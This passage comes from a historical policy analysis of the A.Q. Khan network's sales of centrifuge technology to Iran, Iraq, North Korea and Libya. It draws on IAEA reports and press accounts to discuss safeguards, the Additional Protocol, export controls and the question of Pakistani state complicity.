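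Iran complained about the quality of the P-1 parts. In a follow-up report under the same title two months later, the IAEA recorded up to ten meetings between Iran and the middlemen from 1996 to 1999. Iran said the meetings were about faulty parts and technical questions, and denied that they had covered the P-2. By 2007 it was telling inspectors that the network had handed over a full set of P-2 drawings in Dubai in 1996 to make up for the bad P-1 parts. Members of the network confirmed this. Tahir also claimed to have sent three complete P-2 machines in 1997, but he had no documents to support this, and the IAEA had no credible procurement evidence of such a purchase.

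Iran said it did not test P-1 machines successfully until the end of the 1990s, more than ten years after its first purchase. But Albright and Hinderstein thought that Iran would probably never have mastered centrifuges without the network. The parts served as models to copy, the drawings let Iranian engineers skip years of research, and the middlemen were available to answer questions. The sale was worth more to Iran than the output of the 500 machines, because Iran was learning to make thousands of its own.

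### The papers from the farm

Inspectors in Iraq found the 1990 offer while the deliveries to Iran were still under way. In August 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected and directed inspectors to a farm he owned. The huge collection of documents there included the intelligence memo that named Khan and mentioned his company in Dubai.

The IAEA investigated, and by November 1996, according to Ritter, its analysts had noted that Khan was technically able to provide what the offer described. They also knew of a middleman linked to Khan who had an office in Dubai and was possibly connected to a Swiss company that had helped Iraq obtain centrifuge material. In September 1997 inspectors interviewed the man who had run the Iraqi front company in 1990.

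The inquiry stalled in Pakistan. The IAEA tried to interview Khan, but former inspectors said Pakistani officials repeatedly frustrated these attempts (Linzer, 2002). Pakistan said its own investigation had found that the offer was a fraud by someone with no connection to the government.

ElBaradei summarised the case in a report that Annan (1999), in *Lettre datée du 8 février 1999*, forwarded to the Security Council. Iraqi officials insisted that they had not taken up the offer, because the risk of exposing their programme far outweighed the possible benefit. They had given the IAEA too little information to identify the foreigner who made the offer. ElBaradei listed the matter among the gaps in the IAEA's knowledge of Iraq's programme and concluded that these gaps did not prevent full monitoring of Iraq. He was probably right about monitoring, but the report did not mention Khan or Pakistan,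 so the Council could not have learned from it that the man who ran Pakistan's enrichment plant might be selling bomb designs.

Albright and Hinderstein (2004), in *Documents Indicate A.Q. Khan Offered Nuclear Weapons Designs to Iraq in 1990*, called the inquiry inconclusive. *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan* reports that IAEA officials were nevertheless convinced that the offer was genuine. Its resemblance to the Iranian deals supports their view. In both cases the sellers used a one-page offer, worked through Dubai and promised parts and advice. But inspectors could not make that comparison in the 1990s, because Iran did not show them its one-page offer from 1987 until 2005. The Security Council had given the IAEA sweeping powers in Iraq, but no authority over a seller in Pakistan or a trading company in Dubai.

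According to Albright and Hinderstein, Western intelligence agencies suspected by the early 1990s that Pakistan was helping Iran's centrifuge programme, but did little to stop it.

### The Additional Protocol of 1997

The IAEA took longer to reform inspections than suppliers took to agree on their list. In 1992 its board reaffirmed that the agency could request special inspections at undeclared sites. The board also asked states to report a new nuclear plant as soon as they decided to build it, instead of shortly before they put uranium in it. In 1993 the agency started a wider review, called "Programme 93+2" because it was due to finish within two years.

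Inspectors could start using some new methods under existing agreements, such as wiping surfaces at declared sites for traces of uranium. A few microscopic particles can show how highly the uranium was enriched. Other changes needed new legal powers, and in May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model text for them, the Additional Protocol.

A state that accepts the Protocol must describe to the IAEA its uranium mines, every building on its nuclear sites, and its research on enrichment, even if the research involves no uranium. It must also report where anyone in the country makes certain equipment, including key centrifuge parts. Comprehensive safeguards had required almost none of this information. The state must also report its exports of trigger-list equipment every three months and confirm imports if the IAEA asks.

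The Protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access" to check these declarations. They can visit any place on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for an inspection. They can also ask to take environmental samples elsewhere in the country. If the state cannot provide access there, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors by other means.

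Under the Protocol, inspectors in Iraq could have asked to see the other three-quarters of the Tuwaitha site. But the Protocol is voluntary, so a state with something to hide can decline to sign it. Iran did not sign until 18 December 2003, after inspectors had begun to uncover its programme, and never ratified it.

### Would wider access have exposed Iran earlier?

Critics can fairly say that governments designed both reforms around Iraq, which hid plants from inspectors and bought industrial goods in Europe. In Khan's business, the seller was hidden too. The main objection is that the Protocol could have exposed Khan's customer without detecting Khan himself.

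The law partly supports this objection. In September 2005 the IAEA listed Iran's failures to meet its safeguards obligations, including uranium that Iran imported in 1991 and did not report, centrifuge tests with uranium in 1999 and 2002, and the undeclared Kalaye Electric Company workshop where those tests took place. The list does not include the purchase of the centrifuges, because the old agreement did not require Iran to report equipment. Under the Protocol, Iran would have had to declare its centrifuge research.

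Sampling also worked once inspectors had access. Iran told the IAEA in 2003 that it had made its centrifuges itself. After inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared, Iran admitted that the parts had come from abroad. In May 2005 the IAEA obtained old centrifuge components from another country for comparison, and the results mostly supported Iran's claim that the particles had arrived with the imported parts. If inspectors had sampled Kalaye in the late 1990s, they might have discovered the foreign supply years earlier.

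But inspectors would have needed a reason to go there. The Protocol does not let them check locations mechanically or systematically, and a small workshop outside a declared site looks like any other workshop. Reconnaissance photographs revealed the magnets in Iraq, and an opposition group publicised Iran's secret enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002. Earlier access would have helped most if the governments that suspected a Pakistani connection in the early 1990s had shared what they knew.

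The IAEA also needed more than the Protocol to reconstruct the deals. In September 2005 its board urged Iran to provide interviews, procurement records and access to military workshops, and acknowledged that these requests went beyond Iran's formal obligations. Shipping papers showed that deliveries had begun in January 1994, although Iran had said it first met the middlemen that October. Stamps in an official's passport then supported Iran's revised account of two trips in 1993. When inspectors asked about dual-use purchases by a military-linked research centre, Iran replied that neither its safeguards agreement nor the Protocol required it to declare goods for conventional activities.

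Export reporting had a similar weakness. Albright and Hinderstein point out that a smuggler hides the purpose of a trigger-list item, so the exporting government does not know it has anything to report. They thought reports on dual-use goods, which the Protocol does not require, would be more useful because smugglers are more likely to get a licence for those goods, even if by lying about the intended use.

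On balance, the Protocol would have improved the chances, perhaps considerably, of finding Iran's programme between 1997 and 2002, but it came too late for the 1987 and 1993 deals. It offered much less against the supplier. Pakistan had no comprehensive safeguards agreement for the Protocol to supplement, so it had no duty to tell the IAEA about centrifuge parts that left Khan's laboratory.

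## 1993–2002: North Korea, and who authorised the sales

While the network was arranging its second sale to Iran in 1993, Pakistan was preparing to buy missiles from North Korea. Khan's laboratory handled the missile deal and later sent centrifuges and designs to North Korea. Because Pakistan's government wanted the missiles, the case bears directly on whether Khan sold enrichment technology for his own profit or with his superiors' approval.

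### Missiles for Pakistan

Pakistan and North Korea had traded conventional arms since the 1970s, and both had helped Iran in its war with Iraq. *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a November 2006 Congressional Research Service report for American lawmakers, describes how the missile trade grew out of these contacts. Pakistani officials went to North Korea in 1992 to see a prototype of the No Dong, a medium-range missile, and returned in 1993 for a flight test. Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto visited Pyongyang that December. Many analysts believe missile sales were on her agenda, although she denied it.

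In April 1998 Pakistan tested the Ghauri, a missile based on North Korea's No Dong that could carry a nuclear warhead 1,500 kilometres. It is less certain how much missile equipment North Korea supplied. According to one report, it sent five to twelve sets of parts from 1994 to 1997, which North Korea denies. Many observers think Pakistan also received 12 to 25 complete missiles. Intelligence agencies counted about nine flights a month from North Korea in early 1998, and Khan apparently made 13 trips there.

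Accounts also differ on how Pakistan paid. In 1996 its foreign currency reserves were $773 million, enough for about three weeks of imports, so bartering centrifuge technology would have been attractive. General Pervez Musharraf, who took power in 1999, insisted that "whatever we bought from North Korea is with money". He had good reason to say so, because a barter would have implicated the army and the government and might have led to American sanctions.

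### Centrifuges for North Korea

There is less evidence about what North Korea received. Its interest in enrichment predated the missile deal, and in 1987 the West German company Leybold reportedly sold it a furnace suitable for making centrifuge parts. According to Pollack's *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan* (2012), Khan is said to have told a Pakistani general that he had supplied North Korea in the 1980s with goods it could not use.

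The main deliveries probably came later. A Pakistani official involved in investigating Khan said North Korea had ordered P-1 centrifuge components from 1997 to 2000. In his 2006 memoir, Musharraf put the total at nearly two dozen centrifuges, some of them Pakistan's most advanced. A Japanese press report gave a figure of 2,000 to 3,000 rotors, the spinning parts of the machines.

Khan also claimed that North Korea had "maybe 3,000 or even more" centrifuges by 2002, and that Pakistan had provided machinery, drawings and advice for at least six years (Smith and Warrick 2009). The Washington Post, which reported his account, could not confirm it. Two dozen centrifuges would be useful mainly as models to copy, but 3,000 could produce enough material for about one and a half bombs a year at the rate Albright and Hinderstein estimated for the P-1.

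Musharraf had a motive to give a low figure, but a small delivery fits better with what North Korea did next. According to the CIA, it began seeking centrifuge materials in large quantities in 2001, which suggests that it intended to build most of the machines itself. It tried suppliers in China, Japan, Russia and Europe. Fitzpatrick mentions an attempt to buy inverters from a Japanese firm affiliated with an association of Korean residents. The Washington Post reported that construction work and orders for high-strength aluminium had alerted the United States. Purchases from ordinary companies therefore gave foreign governments a much better chance of noticing the programme than deliveries straight from Khan's laboratory did.

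In late 2010 North Korea showed American visitors what appeared to be a working centrifuge plant, with machines that Pollack says resembled the P-2. The resemblance supports the claim that Khan supplied P-2 technology, but does not establish when he supplied it or how much.

### The 1998 letter

A one-page letter to Khan, dated 15 July 1998, is the only published document said to come from the trade itself. It bears the name of Jon Byong Ho, a senior North Korean official who managed arms exports. Dawn's *Gen (retd) Karamat, Lt-Gen (retd) Zulfiqar deny charge* (2011) quotes its claim that one Pakistani officer had received $3 million and a second officer $500,000 and some jewellery. The writer asked Khan to hand over "the agreed documents, components, etc." for a plane that was bringing missile components to Pakistan.

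Khan gave the letter to Simon Henderson, a British journalist, who passed it to the Washington Post, which published it in 2011. Henderson wrote in a piece for the Washington Institute that he and Khan had corresponded since the early 1980s. Khan also said he had delivered the cash himself, in a canvas bag and in cartons, one with fruit on top. Jehangir Karamat, the army chief from 1996 to 1998 and the alleged recipient of the $3 million, called the report "totally false". The other officer, Zulfiqar Khan, called the letter a fabrication.

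An unnamed specialist quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Memo from Jon Byong Ho* (2011) thought the letter was genuine because parts of it hurt Khan's own case. It presents Khan as in charge of shipping centrifuge parts, although he had begun to blame foreign suppliers. It also accuses the ISI, Pakistan's main intelligence agency, of obstructing the trade and trying to kill North Korea's representative, whose wife died instead. Khan had earlier described the ISI as his partner. Olli Heinonen, who led the IAEA's investigation of the network, said the letter resembled other North Korean notes he had seen.

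The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Did North Korea really bribe Pakistan?* (2011) lists reasons to doubt that the letter is genuine. North Korean correspondence after 1997 normally used the country's own calendar, but this one has only a Western date. It would also have been reckless to mention bribes so casually in writing. Fitzpatrick thought that some of the English was more typical of South Asia than of North Korea.

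The bribery allegation at least predates the article. On 10 December 2003, as the authorities closed in, Khan wrote to his wife that a top general had accepted $3 million from North Korea through him and then told him to send "some drawings and machines". But both documents reached the public through Khan, so one does little to confirm the other. Khan may also have resented Karamat. Krepon (2012) writes in *The Battle of the Khans* that Karamat chose the rival Atomic Energy Commission to run Pakistan's nuclear tests in May 1998 and let Khan take part only after vigorous protests.

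### The collapse of the Agreed Framework

In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two power reactors and a gradual normalisation of relations with the United States. This deal, the Agreed Framework, did not directly address enrichment. North Korea had renounced enrichment plants in a 1992 declaration with South Korea, and the framework required it to take steps to carry out that declaration, but it made little progress.

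The American negotiators knew about the gap. Robert Gallucci, who led them, told Congress in 1995 that if North Korea cheated, it would probably do so with centrifuges. He later said his team had not tried to close the gap because it "did not think it was negotiable". They relied on intelligence agencies to catch any cheating, which was difficult because centrifuge plants are easy to hide. In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was doing secret nuclear work at a site called Kumchang-ni, but inspectors later concluded that the site was not nuclear.

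In 2002 the CIA concluded that North Korea was building a centrifuge plant that could produce enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, possibly by the middle of the decade. It did not know where the plant was. That October, Assistant Secretary of State James Kelly confronted North Korean officials in Pyongyang. *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Kerr, 2002) reported Kelly's account that First Vice Foreign Minister Kang Suk Ju had admitted the programme existed. North Korea later denied both the programme and the admission.

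By the end of the year both sides had abandoned their commitments. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors, restarted its reactor and in 2003 became the first state to leave the NPT. The Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* quotes President George W. Bush as saying that North Korea "was enriching uranium" while the United States kept its side of the agreement. *Did North Korea Cheat* called the American finding a worst-case assessment based on limited and inconclusive intelligence.

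Later evidence supports parts of both views. The plant North Korea revealed in 2010 makes it hard to deny that the country was working on enrichment. But in late 2006 few observers thought it had a working enrichment plant, and it may not have been enriching any uranium in 2002. Bush's statement went further than the CIA's finding that North Korea was building a plant.

Fitzpatrick says the transfer of enrichment technology triggered the framework's breakdown. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, puts more of the blame on Washington. According to the chapter summaries in Stanford University Press' *Table of Contents for Hinge Points*, he argues that ending the deal allowed North Korea to reactivate its plutonium complex. Khan's sale gave the Bush administration grounds to confront North Korea, but the administration could have responded without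 giving up the plutonium freeze.

North Korea tested its first nuclear device, made with plutonium, in October 2006. *North Korea Hinge Points* (Hecker and Serbin, 2021) estimates that the country had no nuclear weapons in 2000 and enough material for four to six by 2008. Others thought it already had enough plutonium for one or two before 2002. In those years Khan's technology probably did more harm by helping to end the freeze on plutonium than by enriching any uranium.

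### Did Khan act alone?

Pakistan officially maintained that Khan and a few associates had sold the technology without the government's knowledge, but the details of its account changed. In November 2002 Pakistan's ambassador in Washington said that no technology had ever gone to North Korea. In February 2004, two weeks after Khan's televised confession and pardon, Musharraf said that investigators had found transfers only to Iran and Libya. He admitted the sales to North Korea in his memoir two years later.

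Musharraf also wrote there that he had suspected Khan as early as 1999, after a report that North Korean nuclear experts had come posing as missile engineers and were receiving secret briefings. But Khan ran the laboratory until March 2001. Even if Musharraf approved none of the sales, he knew enough to investigate while North Korea was still ordering parts.

In a thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, *The A. Q. Khan network causes and implications*, Clary (2005) called Khan "largely a rogue actor outside of state oversight". According to Dawn, Clary reasoned that the state had little to gain from the network's sales and would have run serious risks by joining in. The clearest beneficiaries were Khan and his associates, who had bank accounts in Pakistan, Dubai and Switzerland. This reasoning is less persuasive for North Korea than for Libya, because North Korea supplied a missile that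 Pakistan badly wanted.

Khan has given several incompatible accounts of who was responsible. In the letter to his wife he blamed generals, and in his 2004 confession he took sole responsibility. In later interviews he said that Musharraf and the army were involved in a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000. C3S's *A.Q.Khan Gagged, Threatened With In Camera Trial* reports that this claim embarrassed even his traditional supporters. Deccan Herald's *Pak helped N Korea build nukes* reports his claim of a tacit agreement between the two governments, under which his laboratory would advise on centrifuges and North Korea would help fit a nuclear warhead to the Ghauri. By 2011 he was blaming foreign members of the network.

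Some of Khan's other claims are also doubtful. He said North Korean officials had shown him parts of three finished warheads in 1999, when by Hecker's estimate the country had none. 38 North's *How A.Q. Khan Helped Distort America’s DPRK Policy* (2010) warned readers against treating such stories as new revelations. The arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis called Khan "a perp, trying to save his own skin and repair his reputation". Khan's word is therefore weak evidence against any particular general, although he could be right that some knew.

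Hassan Abbas, a former Pakistani police officer who took part in the investigation of Khan, believes responsibility varied by deal, according to *The Paradoxical State*, Open Magazine's review of his book. In his view, the army chief of the late 1980s, Aslam Beg, supported helping Iran, but Khan acted on his own in the mid-1990s sale to Iran. The state arranged a barter with North Korea in 1994, while Khan initiated the late-1990s transfers there and those to Libya.

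Fitzpatrick describes a similar range, from Khan's purchases for Pakistan's own programme, which the state authorised and paid for while leaving Khan great freedom, to the Libyan sales, which were almost entirely private business. The North Korean deals probably fall between the two, since the missile purchase was state policy and the centrifuge transfers grew out of it. If the bribery allegation is true, an officer approved the transfers for his own gain, which is different from a decision by the state.

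### Weak control over the laboratory

Pakistan's political system makes it harder to say what "the state" approved. Feroz Khan's *Pakistan Political Transitions and Nuclear Management* describes a decade after 1988 in which the president, the prime minister and the army chief shared power. Control of the nuclear programme passed from the president to the army chief in 1993. Any of the three might have known about a deal that the others had not approved.

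Clary's thesis, which Feroz Khan helped supervise, shows how the programme's origins added to the problem. Pakistan had given A.Q. Khan's purchasing operation secrecy and freedom so that it could get around foreign controls, and both later helped him sell. The laboratory's security staff reported to him, and their job was to keep its secrets from outsiders. Clary concluded that governments find it hard to weigh abstract safety concerns against an urgent need for speed and flexibility.

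Loose control explains more of the evidence than either simple account. Musharraf's government could receive warnings without learning the full extent of the trade, and Khan could believe that a general's support for one deal covered the next. The missile trade also gave officials an innocent explanation for flights and visits. Loose control does not excuse those officials, because they had the authority to tighten it.

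### Would better export laws have helped?

Stricter export laws in Pakistan would not have stopped the sales if senior officials approved them. In mid-2000 the government published procedures for exporting nuclear goods, including gas centrifuges. The commerce ministry withdrew the notice within days. The US State Department reportedly thought that the list of goods came from international control lists and did not authorise such exports. Pakistan's regulations exempted agencies under the Ministry of Defence, so a weapons laboratory under military control could have legally avoided them.

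Foreign governments could then only put pressure on Pakistan. The United States was again reluctant to do so because, after the attacks of September 2001, it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, as it had in the 1980s. In October 2002 Secretary of State Colin Powell said that he was more concerned about the present than the past, and that Musharraf had assured him no such trade was going on. In March 2003 the State Department told Congress that the facts about possible nuclear transfers did not justify sanctions.

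If Khan acted without approval, Pakistan's internal controls failed. Independent security officers, audits of the laboratory's stock and checks on its cargo might have exposed him. No international rule required Pakistan to have any of these, and IAEA inspectors had no access to his laboratory.

### A possible fourth customer

Khan may also have had a customer that nobody has identified. IAEA investigators traced almost all the centrifuge parts and materials from the network's later production for Libya, but some records matched nothing they had found. Heinonen told Pollack that the missing shipments might have been destroyed, dumped or stored. Members of the network also spoke of "the fourth customer", but investigators did not learn whom they meant. Suspicion fell on several countries in the Middle East. One lead was a large building in Syria that resembled plans for Libya's enrichment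 plant, but it turned out to be a cotton-spinning factory.

Pollack suggests that the network also supplied India, Pakistan's main enemy. He argues that only Iran, North Korea and India are known to operate centrifuges similar to Pakistan's. Indian government tenders for parts describe a machine that closely resembles Pakistan's P-2 centrifuge. According to a South African court document, Gerhard Wisser, an engineer who supplied Khan's laboratory, also sold equipment to India's centrifuge programme from the late 1980s. Musharraf wrote that there was a "strong probability" that India's programme had roots in the Dubai network.

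Pollack's case that Khan sold to India is circumstantial and highly speculative. Wisser could have sold to India without telling Khan, and India could have obtained a Urenco design from someone else. The timing is also a problem, because India was experimenting with advanced centrifuges before 1992, several years before the production that left the unexplained records. Pollack answers the objection that Khan hated India by noting that Khan often cheated his customers and thought little of Indian enrichment. But Pollack cites no payment, delivery or admission that connects Khan himself to a sale there.

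## 1997–2003: Libya orders a complete enrichment plant

Libya asked the Khan network for much more than Iran or North Korea had. Those countries bought samples, parts and drawings, then set out to build their own centrifuges. Libya ordered a complete enrichment plant with 10,000 centrifuges, and the network hired workshops outside Pakistan to make most of it. When Libya renounced nuclear weapons in December 2003, it had crates of parts from several countries but no working cascade.

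The fullest account of the deal is the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008). Inspectors compared Libya's statements with shipping and payment records and interviewed members of the network. They called a statement "consistent" if it fitted all the evidence, and "not inconsistent" if nothing contradicted it but they had too little evidence to confirm it. They rated Libya's account of its main order "consistent" and its account of earlier dealings with Khan "not inconsistent".

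### From the first offer to the main order

Libya accepted comprehensive safeguards in 1980 and declared a Soviet-built research reactor at Tajura. Libya began secret enrichment work soon afterwards. A European expert helped Libyan technicians develop a centrifuge, but they had no working machine when the expert left in 1992.

Khan met a senior Libyan official in January 1984, three years before the network's first sale to Iran, and offered to sell centrifuge technology. The official thought enrichment would require more scientists and industry than Libya had, and Libya declined the offer.

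Khan held further meetings with another official between late 1989 and January 1991, and this time Libya bought from him. It received designs and some components for the P-1, which the IAEA calls the L-1 in its reports on Libya, but no complete machines. The Libyans decided that Khan's information was not worth what they had paid. They also said that the Security Council's 1992 embargo, a response to the bombing of airliners, had kept them from carrying out the agreement. The embargo can only partly explain this, because it was still in force in 1997, when the network delivered complete machines. Much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai, and the network sold some of it to Iran.

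Libya left these early contacts out of the timeline it gave the IAEA in December 2003. Inspectors learned of them in 2007 from members of the network. Crail's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* states that the omissions did not suggest that Libya was trying to keep a weapons capability.

In 1995 Libya decided to revive its programme and contacted the network again to get the faster P-2 centrifuge, which the IAEA calls the L-2. Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, who organised the network's sales, later told Malaysian police that he and Khan had met Libyan officials in Istanbul in 1997, and afterwards in Casablanca and Dubai. The Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation on* (2004) names Mohamad Matuq Mohamad, who ran the nuclear programme, as the leader of the Libyan delegation.

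The network delivered 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges and parts for 200 more in 1997. In September 2000 it sent two P-2 machines as samples. Libya then ordered 5,000 P-2s and later raised the order to 10,000, with all the pipes, pumps, electrical drives and other equipment a plant needs.

Libya also bought about 2 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges spin as a gas. The IAEA's samples contained only natural and depleted uranium, so the Malaysian police were wrong to describe the material as enriched uranium in their summary of Tahir's account of a flight from Pakistan. Inspectors worked out the route the cylinders had taken, but by 2008 they had not confirmed where the uranium came from.

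### Who made the parts

A P-2 centrifuge has about 100 different components, so Albright and Hinderstein calculate that Libya's order came to roughly a million parts, for a plant meant to make about ten weapons' worth of uranium a year. Normally only governments or large government-backed companies can supply such a plant whole.

The IAEA lists 13 countries in which companies or individuals made or shipped goods for the order: Germany, Italy, Japan, Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. This does not mean that their governments knew, or even that all the companies did. Minty, who chaired South Africa's non-proliferation council, gives a figure of more than 30 countries in *A Minty on illicit international nuclear weapons proliferation network* (2007), but that figure covers everything the network did.

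Tahir, a Sri Lankan, coordinated the work from Dubai. He had taken over his family's trading company in 1985 and met Khan while selling air-conditioning equipment to Khan's laboratory. According to the Mail & Guardian's *SA's nuclear bazaar* (2006), he told German investigators that he had handled $85 million from Libya.

Tahir described the network to the Malaysian police as a loose group with no head or deputy head. He had reason to play down his own role, but the IAEA's findings partly support his account. The IAEA found that the centrifuge know-how came from a single source, while several intermediaries coordinated the deliveries and subcontracted the manufacturing.

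The network gave each workshop parts that suited its equipment. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors, power supplies and magnets from components imported from Europe and elsewhere. One part, the motor housing, passed through at least four countries before it reached Libya. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) shows that a Malaysian company bought the aluminium from a dealer in Singapore and had it sent to Switzerland. A Swiss firm shaped it, and a workshop in Turkey then put in the motor.

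The equipment that would have linked the centrifuges into a plant came from South Africa. Gerhard Wisser, the engineer who had supplied Khan's laboratory, went to Dubai for technical talks in July 1999. His colleague Daniel Geiges then approached Johan Meyer, whose company, Tradefin Engineering, built most of the equipment. The equipment included systems to feed uranium gas into the machines, draw off the product and waste, and monitor the process.

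DW reported that Wisser and Geiges soon realised the drawings were for an enrichment plant. Wisser said that until mid-2003 he had thought the customer was Pakistan. This is hard to believe, because according to the South African charge sheet, he arranged for two Libyans to inspect the work in June 2002.

Accounts differ on how much of the plant Tradefin had finished. The charge sheet describes equipment for 5,832 centrifuges. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab* (2004) reports Libya's statement that its engineers had studied a complete set of equipment for all 10,000 centrifuges on a visit to another African country, almost certainly South Africa.

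### Scomi Precision Engineering

The best-known workshop was Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, in the Malaysian town of Shah Alam. It was a subsidiary of an oil-services group and had about 30 permanent staff, who made parts for cars and the oil and gas industry. In 2001 Tahir offered the company an order that he said was for oil and gas components for a customer in Dubai.

Tahir sent Urs Tinner, a Swiss technician whose father had dealt with Khan since the 1980s, to the factory as a consultant. Tinner installed the machine tools and recommended which metal to buy. He took back his drawings each time the staff finished a component, and erased the copies on the factory's computer. He told the staff he was protecting trade secrets, and they accepted this.

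According to its records, SCOPE made 14 types of component and shipped them to Dubai in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that the company supplied 15 percent of the parts meant for Libya, which is consistent with its making 14 of about 100 types. The police valued the order at 13 million ringgit, then about $3.4 million, or about 4 percent of the money Tahir said he had handled.

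The network could probably have replaced SCOPE without much trouble. Che Lokman, who answered reporters' questions about the factory, said up to 30 other Malaysian companies could make the same components (Taipei Times, 2004).

### A casing's route to Libya

SCOPE's products included the outer casing of the P-2, a fixed aluminium cylinder that surrounds the spinning part. The table shows the steps from the purchase of the metal to the casing's arrival in Libya.

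| Stop | Law or inspection | What officials could see | Why nobody intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore: a dealer sells SCOPE partly machined aluminium | Export controls on listed goods | A metal dealer supplying an engineering company | The Royal Malaysia Police say the metal was not a controlled item |
| Shah Alam: SCOPE machines the casing | IAEA safeguards and Malaysia's Atomic Energy Licensing Act | A small factory with no uranium on site | Safeguards covered nuclear material, and the act had no provision on such parts |
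| Malaysian border: SCOPE ships the casing to Dubai | The same act. Malaysia had not signed the Additional Protocol | Papers naming a trading company in Dubai | The exporter needed no nuclear licence, and Malaysia had no duty to report the export to the IAEA |
| Dubai: the network sends the casing on to Libya | The United Arab Emirates was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group | Crates for a local company, with a false statement of the end user | The buyer looked legitimate, and the group's export rules did not bind the government |
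| Libya: the casing goes into storage | Comprehensive safeguards | Libya's declared reactor and uranium | Libya did not have to report imports of equipment, and inspectors did not know about its secret sites |

Libya, the last stop in the supply chain, broke its safeguards agreement by not telling the IAEA about its pilot centrifuge plant. At the earlier stops, most officials had no rule to enforce. Dawn's *Suspect in nuclear scandal arrested* reports that Malaysian officials repeatedly said Tahir had apparently violated no regulations and was "a free man", although they later arrested him.

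Even a thorough inspection might not have revealed what SCOPE's parts were for. After Western governments seized a cargo of them in October 2003, Malaysian police showed photographs of the parts to the country's nuclear licensing board and its nuclear research institute. The experts could not say for certain that the parts belonged to a centrifuge. The licensing board wrote that they could fit "many industrial or home components". The police concluded that officials needed to know about the network before they could work out the parts' purpose. A catch-all control would have let Malaysia stop the goods, but officials would still have needed a reason to suspect them.

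The police had a reason to play down Malaysia's part, since the prime minister's son co-owned the company. They argued that the export would have been legal even under the Additional Protocol, because the seized parts did not make up a complete centrifuge. This argument is weak, since the Protocol also covers some centrifuge parts. But Malaysia could have reported the export only if it had known what the parts were.

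The police also said that no Malaysian factory could make a complete centrifuge, and that SCOPE lacked the know-how to make the rotating parts. But invoices obtained by the Institute for Science and International Security show that in June 2002 the Singapore dealer billed Tinner for high-strength aluminium tubes as well as ordinary metal. The institute says that the tubes were for P-1 rotors, and that another Malaysian company near SCOPE made them into rotors. These tubes were on international dual-use lists and usually needed a licence, so export officials had a better chance of noticing this order than the casings, if the dealer applied for a licence and told them the real use.

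Unlike Malaysia, South Africa had a law requiring a permit to make or export the systems that Tradefin built, which were on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list. Tradefin's partners did not apply for one. They described the equipment as a water purification plant and drew up a fake contract for a buyer in Jordan. The authorities did not search Tradefin until September 2004, more than eight months after Libya had disclosed its programme. The law then allowed prosecutors to charge people with making and trying to export the equipment. Wisser pleaded guilty to both, according to the South African Council for the Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction's *Conviction of Mr G Wisser for contraventions of nuclear control regulations* (2007).

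### The missing rotors

Parts for the P-2s began arriving in Libya in large quantities in December 2002. A year later Libya still had no rotating parts for the 10,000 machines it had ordered, and a centrifuge cannot enrich uranium without a rotor. It had only two sample rotor assemblies, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *P2 Rotor Assembly*. Inspectors found the other P-2 parts boxed and unopened in January 2004.

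The network had tried to solve this problem in South Africa. Tradefin was to make the P-2 rotors, which are among the hardest centrifuge parts to produce, and in late 2000 the network shipped in a controlled machine tool to make them. The attempt failed, and by the end of 2001 the tool was on its way back to Dubai. American investigators eventually recovered it in Libya.

Libya had meanwhile ordered a workshop, known as Project 1001. Albright and Hinderstein say it was originally meant to make spare and additional centrifuges after the network had delivered the first 10,000, but they think it might also have had to make any components the network could not supply. The machine tool's arrival in Libya suggests that the network had left the rotors, which were among the hardest parts to make, to Libya, its least experienced partner.

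Tahir said that seven or eight Libyan technicians went to Spain twice to learn to operate a lathe. Foreign experts taught others welding, computerised machining, heat treatment and quality control. But Libya told the IAEA that its staff had received no practical training in assembling or running centrifuges.

### Problems with the older machines

Libya did no better with the P-1s. The parts for 200 extra machines came without aluminium rotors or magnets, so Libya could not complete them. Libya said it first tested a single P-1 successfully in October 2000, three years after the delivery.

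Technicians then started to install three small cascades, of 9, 19 and 64 machines. None was complete in April 2002, when Libya decided to move the equipment for security reasons. Libya said it never put uranium into the machines. Inspectors found traces of enriched uranium on some of the equipment but concluded that they had come from abroad on second-hand parts. At least one casing had been in use in the supplier country until 1987.

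The plant would also have run short of uranium hexafluoride, the form of uranium it needed. Libya had imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate around 1980 but could not convert it. A conversion plant it had bought from a Japanese company arrived without assembly or operating instructions and lacked the equipment to make the hexafluoride. Libya had discussed buying 20 tonnes of the hexafluoride from the network but received only about 2 tonnes. A plant of 10,000 P-2s would have needed far more every year.

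Some of these failures were the network's fault. Tahir told police that Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer, had failed to get pipes from South Africa for the workshop, although Libya had already paid for them. Lerch's lawyers reportedly denied his guilt.

Quality was also a problem. In March 2002 the Singapore dealer asked a supplier for a discount because about 20 percent of the aluminium tubes the supplier had delivered were poorly made. SCOPE had checked the tubes and sent drawings of the defects at Tinner's request. Tinner, who became a CIA source, has since said that he falsified some components. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks the drawings show that he still wanted the parts to work in early 2002.

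### The weapon documents

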